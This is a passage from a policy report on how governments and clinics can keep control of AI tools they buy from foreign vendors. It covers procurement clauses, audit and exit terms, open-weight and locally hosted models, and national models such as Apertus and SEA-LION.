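That makes 5,400 errors over the three years. Those patients would have had better treatment even if the tool was dropped when the grant ended. The second trial is a reason for caution, because it did not show that fewer errors led to fewer treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards than Penda's might gain more, but those clinics may not have the electronic records that the tool needs.

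This argument works only if losing the tool leaves the clinic no worse off than if it had never had it. The comparison group in Nairobi is some reassurance, since its 51 clinicians treated more than 4,600 patients without the tool and had a similar rate of treatment failure. But those clinicians had not spent years relying on it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long use could weaken clinicians' own judgement, though it could also improve it. In the first study, the share of visits that triggered a serious warning at the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes. Neither study lasted long enough to show which effect would be stronger after several years.

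The risk is much greater if a ministry hires fewer clinicians or farm advisers because it has the tool, since it would lack both the tool and the staff when the service ends. Horizon 1000's partners say their tools will support health workers rather than replace them. A ministry could hold them to that by checking staff numbers each year.

A clinic that loses access to a foreign model may also have simpler software to fall back on. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added simple decision trees to its records system to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, with other efforts to improve care, the share of treatment that followed guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. The reminders covered far fewer conditions than AI Consult does, and clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories and diagnosing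 patients. But the reminders needed no language model, so a clinic that kept them up to date would still have some help if a vendor's model went offline.

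## What can contracts and procurement rules secure?

The public announcements about AI tools for African clinics omit who may publish an evaluation and what happens when the funding ends. Governments usually settle such questions in a contract, and they no longer have to write the terms from scratch. A public buyer can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to its contract, though the clauses are a working document and their use is voluntary. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office known as M-25-22, sets firmer rules for American federal agencies. It applies to contracts tendered or renewed since 30 September 2025. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that advises governments on procurement, offers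 guidance to buyers anywhere.

The table compares the two official texts. *Escrow* means that a third party holds a copy of the supplier's software and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. *Step-in rights* let the customer take over a failing service or bring in another contractor to do so.

| Clause | EU clauses for high-risk AI | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and audit | Once a year and after any substantial modification | Required, with the agency's own test data |
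| Logs | Supplier hands them over at the end; live access is optional | Not mentioned |
| Publishing results | Buyer may publish an audit's conclusions | Contract may not stop agencies sharing test results internally |
| Repair | At once, or by the buyer's deadline after an audit | Encouraged |
| Notice of new features | None, but documents must keep up with substantial modifications | Agencies should consider it |
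| Return to an older version | None | Encouraged |
| Data at the end | Buyer's data on request, in a common format | Terms on portability required |
| Escrow or step-in | None | None |

### Whom an audit clause binds

The EU audit clause lets auditors interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and demand any information they need, but it binds only the supplier. If a local firm builds a hospital's chatbot on a foreign model, the company that trained the model is not a party to the contract and cannot be audited under it. The law firm Baker Botts describes contractors whose link to the model provider is a "non-negotiable click-through API agreement". Such contractors have no audit rights over the provider to pass on to a public body.

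A large buyer can require its contractor to impose the same duties on subcontractors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's central purchasing, has tried this in a new clause for language models. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend use of a model at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting click-through terms. A contractor whose model provider refuses the terms risks losing the federal work, which gives the provider a reason to accept them, but a single foreign hospital can rarely put a provider under that pressure.

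The hospital can realistically get permission to test the model's answers and publish the results, along with its own copy of the logs. A vendor can grant all of this without revealing its weights. Access to training records will probably remain with regulators that have legal powers, such as those under the EU AI Act. M-25-22 recommends withholding test data from the vendor, which is hard with a hosted model, so the contract should also forbid the vendor from storing the test questions or training on them.

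Audits also cost money. Under the EU clauses, the buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, although it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. At the price in the Nairobi trial, Penda's 16 clinics would pay about $16,000 a year for the model. Two auditors at $800 a day would cost as much in ten working days:

2 × 10 × $800 = $16,000

### Putting a deadline on repairs

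A supplier that has reason to think its system breaches the EU model clauses must correct the system immediately. If it misses a deadline the buyer sets after an audit, it is in default. But the clauses leave the required accuracy to an annex the buyer has to write, and without that standard there is nothing for the supplier to breach. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the result an "empty regulatory shell". He expects buyers to fill the annexes by citing emerging technical standards, negotiating with vendors or asking bidders to propose terms, and argues that each route leaves the buyer following rules set by others. He also thinks the few buyers able to write strong annexes would gain little from model clauses.

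The Nigerian hospital with the Hausa chatbot could use its annex to require that the chatbot answer 96 per cent of the hospital's own test questions correctly in Hausa, and that it never advise stopping tuberculosis treatment early in 50 test attempts. A foreign vendor is unlikely to promise to retrain a model within a month for one hospital. The contract could instead give the local contractor a day to stop the dangerous advice by blocking the answer, sending the question to a nurse or switching models. The contractor would probably charge more for taking on that risk.

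Most public chatbots and farm advice services do not count as high-risk, so their buyers would start from the Commission's light version of the clauses. Sanchez-Graells found that the first edition of this version had no default terms on corrective action or audit, and that the 2025 update changed almost nothing. The OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026) still listed the February 2025 text in May 2026. A ministry that uses the light version has to add its own terms on audit and corrective action.

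Notice clauses depend on what the vendor knows. Under GSA's clause, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. A vendor whose new version is better overall may not know that the model's answers in Hausa about tuberculosis have got worse. Notice of every version change, and a period in which both versions run, would protect the hospital better.

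A public body can return to an older version of a model only while the vendor still runs it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some vendors sell a dedicated copy of a model whose version does not change unexpectedly. A dedicated copy can be economical for heavy users but expensive for a small service. On a standard service, the vendor's retirement date will usually apply even if a local contractor has promised otherwise, because the contractor does not control that date.

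### Leaving, and why escrow rarely helps

A handout from the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) lists signs that a customer is trapped, including terms of five years or more with no way to end them early and renewal dates hidden in the small print. It recommends a short first term, renewal that depends on performance, public ownership of data and custom code, and termination on 60 to 90 days' notice.

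That notice period suits a buyer that has already prepared its move, but it is tight if the vendor ends the contract. Checking a rival's model took about 1,950 questions per language in the earlier example, so a hospital that works in three languages would need 488 hours of a doctor's time, or about 12 weeks. One doctor could not finish in 60 days and would barely finish in 90. The hospital should therefore ask for a longer notice period when the vendor ends the contract.

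Clauses on data are among the easiest to get from a foreign vendor, because the vendor gives up little by returning a customer's own records. The EU clauses also give the buyer the supplier's training data, unless an annex excludes it. The maker of a leading closed model would almost certainly insist on the exclusion. M-25-22 requires terms against lock-in, which can include rights to code and models produced under the contract. If the vendor has fine-tuned a closed model for a ministry, the ministry may be able to take the training examples away but not the model.

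GSA's clause also makes the contractor pay part of the cost of removing a system, up to 25 per cent of the order's value, if the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failings. The invented ministry, which paid 2.0 million a year and faced a switching cost of 2.8 million, would recover at most 0.5 million on a one-year order. If it left for any other reason, such as a better offer, it would recover nothing under that provision.

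Escrow works best for ordinary software. Tanzania's health ministry could have hired another firm to repair its database in 2001 if a third party had held the source code and the contract had released it when the supplier stopped fixing faults. For a leading AI model, the vendor would have to deposit the weights, which are among its most valuable property. If a thief copied them, the vendor could never make them secret again. The vendor's government might also forbid depositing them abroad.

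Even a ministry that obtained the weights would need the software and machines to run them, and engineers who understood both. Escrow agreements also tend to release the deposit when a supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting its product, so replacing one version with a newer one would not usually trigger a release. M-25-22 directs agencies to ensure that the components needed to operate a system remain available for as long as necessary, but gives no method for doing this with a closed model.

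A ministry can still ask for escrow of what the local contractor wrote, such as the prompts, the search software and the connections to its records. Step-in rights could similarly let the ministry take over the contractor's cloud account and keep the service running, if the account is transferable and the model vendor accepts the new customer. DSIT avoids part of this problem because it controls the GOV.UK Chat accounts itself.

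### Little evidence of enforcement

There is far more evidence that organisations recommend these clauses than that buyers enforce them. Lu and colleagues point out that governments often keep the details of their AI contracts secret. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that the agencies it spoke to did not regularly collect or share what they had learned from buying AI. In a passage that FedScoop quotes, the GAO warned that agencies were missing chances to reuse good contract terms on data rights and testing. Agencies that do not share the wording of a clause are unlikely to share what happened when someone tried to use it.

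Older cases are discouraging. Ghana's health ministry reportedly skipped the adjudicator provided for in its contract with Lightwave, and the Post Office had to pay Fujitsu extra for logs beyond a yearly limit.

Enforcement is harder when the vendor is abroad, and the EU clauses do not address this because they leave liability and the choice of law to the main contract. A public body can reduce the problem by agreeing to arbitration, since most countries have promised under the 1958 New York Convention to enforce each other's awards. Withholding payment is quicker and needs no court, but it works only if the contract allows it and the vendor cares about the money. It is not an option for a ministry that received its licences free.

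GAO also reported that some officials had trouble finding technical experts to judge vendors' proposals. Agencies without that expertise will probably struggle to judge audits too.

### AI that arrives without a tender

Procurement rules protect a public body only when it buys something, so no official has to approve an exit plan for AI received as a gift. The Open Contracting Partnership spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts for *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* and found that public bodies often get AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features added to existing software. Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic and the credits that came with it are an example.

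New features are especially easy to miss. *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, a summary of GAO's findings, gives the example of GSA, which acquired building-management software that included a chatbot. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products that contain AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. GSA's newer clause narrows this gap by covering document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature.

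A ministry learns more from a month's free trial than from a sales presentation, and M-25-22 tells agencies to test products before they buy. But staff may come to rely on a tool before anyone has negotiated its terms. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to US federal agencies for $1 each for up to a year (GSA, 2025). Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that the big AI companies set low prices in the hope of wide uptake. A ministry has most bargaining power before its staff depend on the tool, so it should agree on logs, data export and the later price before a pilot begins. It can also require its existing software suppliers to leave new AI features off until it approves them.

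### One buyer for a whole government

Central purchasing gives small offices terms they could not negotiate alone. GSA's agreement with OpenAI halves the price per token (the unit of text by which vendors charge) for 27 months from October 2026 and requires no minimum spending. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) reports that state, local and tribal governments can use it too. GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, though it has an interest in reporting a high figure. The lack of a minimum may matter more than the discount, because an agency can leave without paying for services it no longer uses.

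The same arrangement lets one decision affect every customer. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, amid a dispute over its military use. That day, GSA ended its agreement with the company and removed it from the central purchasing schedule. A federal court paused the president's directive on 26 March, and GSA then restored Anthropic's products. Agencies that had built services on Claude did nothing to cause either change. The vendor was American, so this risk came from concentrated purchasing and domestic politics. A foreign government that buys centrally from an American vendor faces the same risk at home, plus the risk of an American order.

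A central buyer can spread the risk by approving several suppliers. The US state of Georgia has a pool of nineteen, many of them small firms that had done little government work. Such a pool protects the buyer if one contractor fails, but it offers less protection if a model that most of the contractors build on becomes unavailable.

### What small buyers can ask for

Even the US government did not get all the contract terms it wanted. GSA's March 2026 draft would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI for any lawful government purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version dropped this licence, protected trade secrets and capped the contractor's liability for removing a system. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August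 that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, and GSA revised the text again. Some of the original demands went well beyond what an agency needs for audit or exit, so not every change was a loss for the public. But a ministry with a few thousand licences is unlikely to win terms that GSA could not.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. A small buyer would do better to press for a few terms that place little burden on the vendor, such as the right to publish test results and keep its own logs, notice of every new version, and time to compare it with the old one. If the vendor offers only standard terms, the buyer can seek some of these protections from a local contractor or choose a vendor whose standard terms already include them.

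A contract could not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, but it could have secured a refund, prompt notice and access to an older model that the export order did not cover. M-25-22 gives foreign governments little guidance here, because it addresses foreign dependence through a policy of buying American.

Several countries could improve their position by buying together. If eight ministries split the $16,000 audit equally, each would pay $2,000. Countries that use Swahili could share test questions and the doctors who mark the answers, although each would still need questions about its own treatment guidelines. A vendor would also have more business to lose if it disappointed the group, so it might finally schedule a fix for a fault in Swahili.

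Governments have little experience of buying AI jointly. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral and the German software firm SAP to supply AI for public administration. Lu and colleagues report that European data centres will host the system and a board of European nationals will oversee it. The two governments are rich and chose European vendors, so their example does not show that poorer countries could win similar terms from an American vendor. Joint buyers also have to agree on a budget, a governing law and a timetable, and a single contract would expose all of them to the same fault or withdrawal. They could limit that exposure by negotiating terms together while each country signs its own contract, keeps its own data and decides when to leave.

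## Do open weights, local hosting or national models restore control?

A contract cannot give a small buyer what the vendor refuses to sell, such as the power to repair a closed model or keep an old version running. Some governments therefore try to change who holds the technology. They can pay to have a foreign vendor's closed model run inside their borders, run an open-weight model themselves, or fund their own. The table scores each remedy against ordinary API access to a closed model.

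| Remedy | Audit | Correct | Retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model hosted locally | Little gain | Little gain | Some gain, if the machines can run without the vendor |
| Open-weight model | Large gain, but training records are usually missing | Large gain for a body with engineers | Large gain, because nobody else can end the version |
| National model | Largest gain, if the developer publishes its data and code | Depends on the developer's staff and budget | Depends on whether the body may use anything else |

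### Closed models on local machines

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the products that American technology companies sell as "sovereign AI". In the mildest form, a company such as Microsoft still owns and runs the cloud but adds software that confines processing to a country or region. Microsoft also lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so it cannot read their data. This protects stored records better than questions sent to a model, because the model has to process readable text.

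A stronger form of local hosting puts a domestic company in charge of the machines. In France, S3NS runs a cloud on Google's technology and Bleu runs one on Microsoft's. French companies control both, which should make it harder for American authorities to demand the data. AWS has set up a separate European cloud staffed by EU residents, but it still owns that cloud, so the legal protection is narrower.

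The strictest form of local hosting disconnects the machines from the vendor's network, and sometimes from the internet. Most of its customers are defence and intelligence agencies. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether even these machines are completely separated.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells complete data centres that it calls AI factories. By June 2026 it had led or supported such projects in 25 countries, often with the national telecoms operator. The country gets its own machines, but could have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another company's chips. OpenAI offers to run its models locally and adapt them to local needs, but says it does not aim to help countries own their models. Smaller firms that market themselves as national alternatives usually depend on foreign chips, clouds or models.

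Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on American companies. Their institute at Stanford has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers consults for Google. Their conclusion is more credible because it undercuts those companies' marketing. But the survey relies on public announcements, so it is better evidence of what the companies offer than of how the products perform.

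Local hosting does little for audit or correction, because the model stays closed to the customer. A local operator would not have escaped the American order of June 2026 either, since a French company running Fable 5 in France would have needed a licence. A disconnected copy could have kept running, but the customer might have broken the order or its own contract by using it.

### What holding the weights allows

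A public body with its own copy of an open-weight model decides when the model changes, which makes an audit easier to repeat. Researchers could rerun a trial of an open-weight model ten years later, which they could not do with the Nairobi trial because it used GPT-4o. The body can also test the model without showing its test questions to a vendor, and can let experts of its choice examine the model's internals.

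Holding the weights also allows the body to retrain the model, and no vendor can withdraw that option as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning. A small job need not take long. Lu and colleagues report that a team in Singapore adapted a Google model with 9 billion weights to South-East Asian languages on eight chips. The work took 1,350 chip-hours, or about a week:

1,350 ÷ 8 ≈ 169 hours

That figure leaves out the months it can take to collect and check the training text. Retraining may also fail to fix the fault, as with the small medical models that did no better in Hausa.

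Nobody abroad can switch off an open model that runs on a public body's own machines. Local hosting also helped national DHIS2 health information systems stay online in 2025. A body that rents machines for its open model loses part of this protection because the host can suspend service, as an American host did with the Ghana health service's DHIMS2. Even then, moving an open model to another host is much easier than replacing a closed one.

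### What the weights leave out

Developers can publish a model's weights without publishing its training records. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data. An auditor could therefore measure how badly such a model handles Kinyarwanda but not find out how much Kinyarwanda text it was trained on.

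The developer also controls future versions. It can stop publishing weights or attach terms that rule out the intended use. When Singapore began work on its own models, the licence for Meta's first Llama model forbade commercial use. The Singaporean team wanted businesses to be able to use its work, so it had to train a model from scratch.

Running a model takes chips and skilled staff. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers on what made open models difficult to use. The most common answers were the cost of computing (27 per cent), security and compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent). Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into working services than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it had little reason to exaggerate these problems. They will probably be harder for a ministry that already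 struggles to maintain a database than for a software company.

Some services need very little equipment. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without an internet connection. Such a tool does one narrow job, but a vendor cannot shut it off.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on a single index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Vendors may have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

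The gap also varies by task. Barry put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It can be much wider in less common languages, as the *HealMed* results for Thai, Swahili and Zulu showed. Newer open models may do better, but a Swahili-speaking clinic could still lose more than three months of progress.

The gap also depends on equipment, so a ministry with one server will be further behind than the headline figures. On another general index, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 behind.

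### Relying on Chinese releases

Most of the popular open models are Chinese. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Tanner and colleagues report 818 million downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, against 601 million for American models and 141 million for European ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download the same model many times.

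Using a downloaded Chinese model differs from sending questions to a company in China because the weights are only numbers and send nothing abroad unless the software around them does. China could not withdraw the copy, but it could stop its companies from publishing newer models. The United States could also interfere, since a ban on open weights might force an American cloud company to stop hosting a Chinese model for a foreign ministry. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

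Another concern is that China's content controls affect its models' answers, as Tanner and colleagues note. This matters more for a school that teaches history than for a clinic that checks drug doses. Whoever holds the weights can test for this influence and retrain the model, though a test may miss bias or a deliberately hidden fault. A public body that chooses an American open model instead currently gives up about three more months of progress, by Raschka's measure.

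### An experiment with Portugal's public services

*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* tested an open-weight model on a real government task. In January 2025 Portugal opened a chatbot on gov.pt, its website for more than 2,300 public services. A large technology company supplies the chatbot. Researchers at the University of Lisbon worked with the agency responsible for the site to build an alternative that answers from the same web pages but runs on local machines. It uses Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained further in Portuguese.

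The Lisbon researchers wrote 146 questions, including 21 that the site could not answer, and prepared a wordier version of each. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 5 by how closely its meaning matched a reference answer. In a separate test, the researchers measured how long models of different sizes took to produce 100 tokens (about a short paragraph) for 100 people at once on ten Nvidia L40 chips.

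| System | Score, direct questions | Score, wordier questions | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, 70 billion weights | 4.14 | 3.97 | 23 seconds |
| Commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | Not measured |
| Local model, 8 billion weights | 2.84 | 2.70 | 1 second |

The larger local model did about as well as the commercial chatbot. Its 0.12-point lead on direct questions is too small to show that it was better, especially since Llama 3.3 did the scoring and may have favoured answers from a model built on it. The local system also mistook about 6 per cent of the questions it should have answered for off-topic ones and rejected them. The researchers could trace this fault to one step in their own software. They knew far less about the commercial chatbot and had to type their questions into it by hand.

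The waits would be a problem in a busy service. With 500 people using the model at once, half waited a minute or more for their 100 tokens. The GOV.UK app would reach about that load if one in a thousand of its 563,000 registered users asked a question at the same moment. More chips would shorten the waits. The smaller model was fast, but its answers were much worse.

The paper says that the costs are within government agencies' reach but gives no price. Suppose that machines, electricity and part of an engineer's time cost $100,000 a year. At the Nairobi trial's price of four cents per patient, a clinic network would need 2.5 million visits a year before its own machines became cheaper than the vendor's service:

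$100,000 ÷ $0.04 = 2,500,000

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it would pay roughly six times as much to run its own model. Several ministries could share the machines, or a government might decide that the extra control is worth the money. But a small service probably wouldn't save money by running its own model.

The experiment did not include members of the public or test how well the system would hold up over months of changing web pages, security patches and staff turnover. It covered one widely spoken language and one fairly low-risk task. A wrong answer about a passport application usually wastes someone's time, but one about tuberculosis treatment can be fatal. The service still depended on American chips and on Meta's decision to publish Llama, though Meta could not take back the copy already in use.

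### What a national model costs

*Buy versus Build an LLM* gives governments a framework for choosing between buying a model, building one and combining the two. Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the options on sovereignty, security, cost, economic effects, available resources, fit with local language and law, and how quickly the technology is changing. They do not recommend one answer for every country. A government might buy a model for routine questions, keep sensitive documents in its own search system, and build only where commercial models serve its people badly.

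Several of the framework's authors led or helped lead the two national programmes it describes, so their account is well informed but not an independent evaluation.

Switzerland's Apertus was a model trained from scratch. Public researchers used the country's new Alps supercomputer, which has 11,000 AI chips. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, took about 6 million chip-hours. Singapore's SEA-LION programme also began from scratch, with two small models, but then switched to adapting open models from abroad. Its team adapted a Llama model of the same size as Apertus in about 76,000 chip-hours. Lu and colleagues' figures for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour, which gives a rough comparison:

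Training from scratch: 6,000,000 × $2 = $12 million

Adapting an open model: 76,160 × $2 ≈ $152,000

These sums cover only the final training run. Failed attempts and experiments can make the total computing bill between 1.2 and 4 times as large, and computing may be the smaller part of the cost. Tanner and colleagues put Singapore's investment in SEA-LION at roughly $52 million, which presumably paid mostly for staff, data and other versions. The SEA-LION team had to interview people in the field because text on subjects such as rural farming was not available online.

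Both programmes aimed to serve languages that large vendors neglect. The Apertus team says its model came close to the best open models on standard tests and led in many languages. SEA-LION's developers cut their main model from 70 billion weights to 27 billion after users in the region said larger ones cost too much to run. Lu and colleagues do not report how many people or public bodies use either model. Neither government requires its agencies to use its national model, so they can still choose a better one.

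Auditors can examine more of Apertus than of most open-weight models, because its developers also published the training data and code. An outsider could check whether the training text covered a particular language or subject. Correcting the model depends on whether the developers still have the staff and money to produce the next version. A national programme that loses its budget can leave a ministry in the same position as Mozambique's, with software that nobody can repair.

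India is spending on a larger scale, with a budget of about $1.14 billion for its IndiaAI Mission, which covers computing and models in Indian languages. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue that India could end up with its own machines and models but no coordinated way to manage updates, correct bias or monitor the models in use. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. They offer no measurements to support the argument, but donor-funded systems often failed for the same reason, when projects paid for software but not for its upkeep.

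### Who would control the model?

One argument for building models domestically is that the skill takes years to develop. Lu and colleagues use the term "capability debt" to mean that a country that never trains models will find it harder to catch up, even if chips get cheaper. They suggest modest early steps, such as small training projects and a country's own tests. These would also help a government that kept buying models to judge what vendors offer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, goes further and says every country needs to build its own AI. His company, which would supply many of the chips, reportedly earns about $30 billion from such projects.

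Tanner and colleagues favour what they call "managed interdependence". A government would list what it depends on, find more than one supplier where it can, and demand systems that work with other suppliers' products. For each dependency, it would ask:

- Would losing this bring everything else to a halt?
- Could the government improve its position within three to five years?
- Are there real alternatives?
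- If not, could contracts or technical design reduce the risk?

A Nigerian health ministry could not make advanced chips within five years, but within months it could write test questions in Hausa and test a second model. Money spent on that work is likely to make a difference.

The weak point of Tanner and colleagues' February 2026 report, published four months before the American order against Anthropic, is its trust in partners. Alliances may help a country buy minerals or share research, but they did not keep Fable 5 available, even to a close ally such as Britain. A second model that the United States could not switch off would have been better protection, and an open-weight model is the cheapest way to get one.

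*Who Can Change Course?* examines who benefits when a country relies less on foreign companies. The review draws on work by the political scientist Daniel Mügge, who found that the European debate had generally focused more on independence and competitiveness than on citizens' control. Local firms and the state could become stronger while patients, workers and local authorities gain no more say over how they use AI.

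Lu and colleagues' framework lists control over how a model treats history, national identity and political debate as an advantage of government ownership. That control may protect a small country from a foreign company's assumptions, but it would also help a government that wanted to hide its own failures. A citizen might then get a franker answer from a foreign model. Tanner and colleagues warn that states could use national AI systems to control their own people.

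The review gives two invented examples of hospitals that lack control for different reasons. In one, a committee has the power to suspend a system, but the hospital cannot work safely without it. In the other, changing systems would be easy, but nobody has to respond when staff report a serious fault. Buying from a domestic company would not solve either problem. Ghana's dispute with Lightwave supports this view because Lightwave was a Ghanaian vendor. The Post Office's prosecutions also support it because the Post Office belonged to the British state.

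The review also suggests looking for better evidence of control than a national label, such as a complaint that led a named official to change a system, a successful trial move to another supplier, or a funded fallback. A list of other vendors or a contractual right to leave is weaker evidence. The review is theoretical and draws on 72 selected sources, and by its own account the international statistics it uses barely measure correction or exit. Governments count chips and models because they are easy to count. They could also publish how many reported faults they fixed, how long each repair took, and when they last ran the service without the model.
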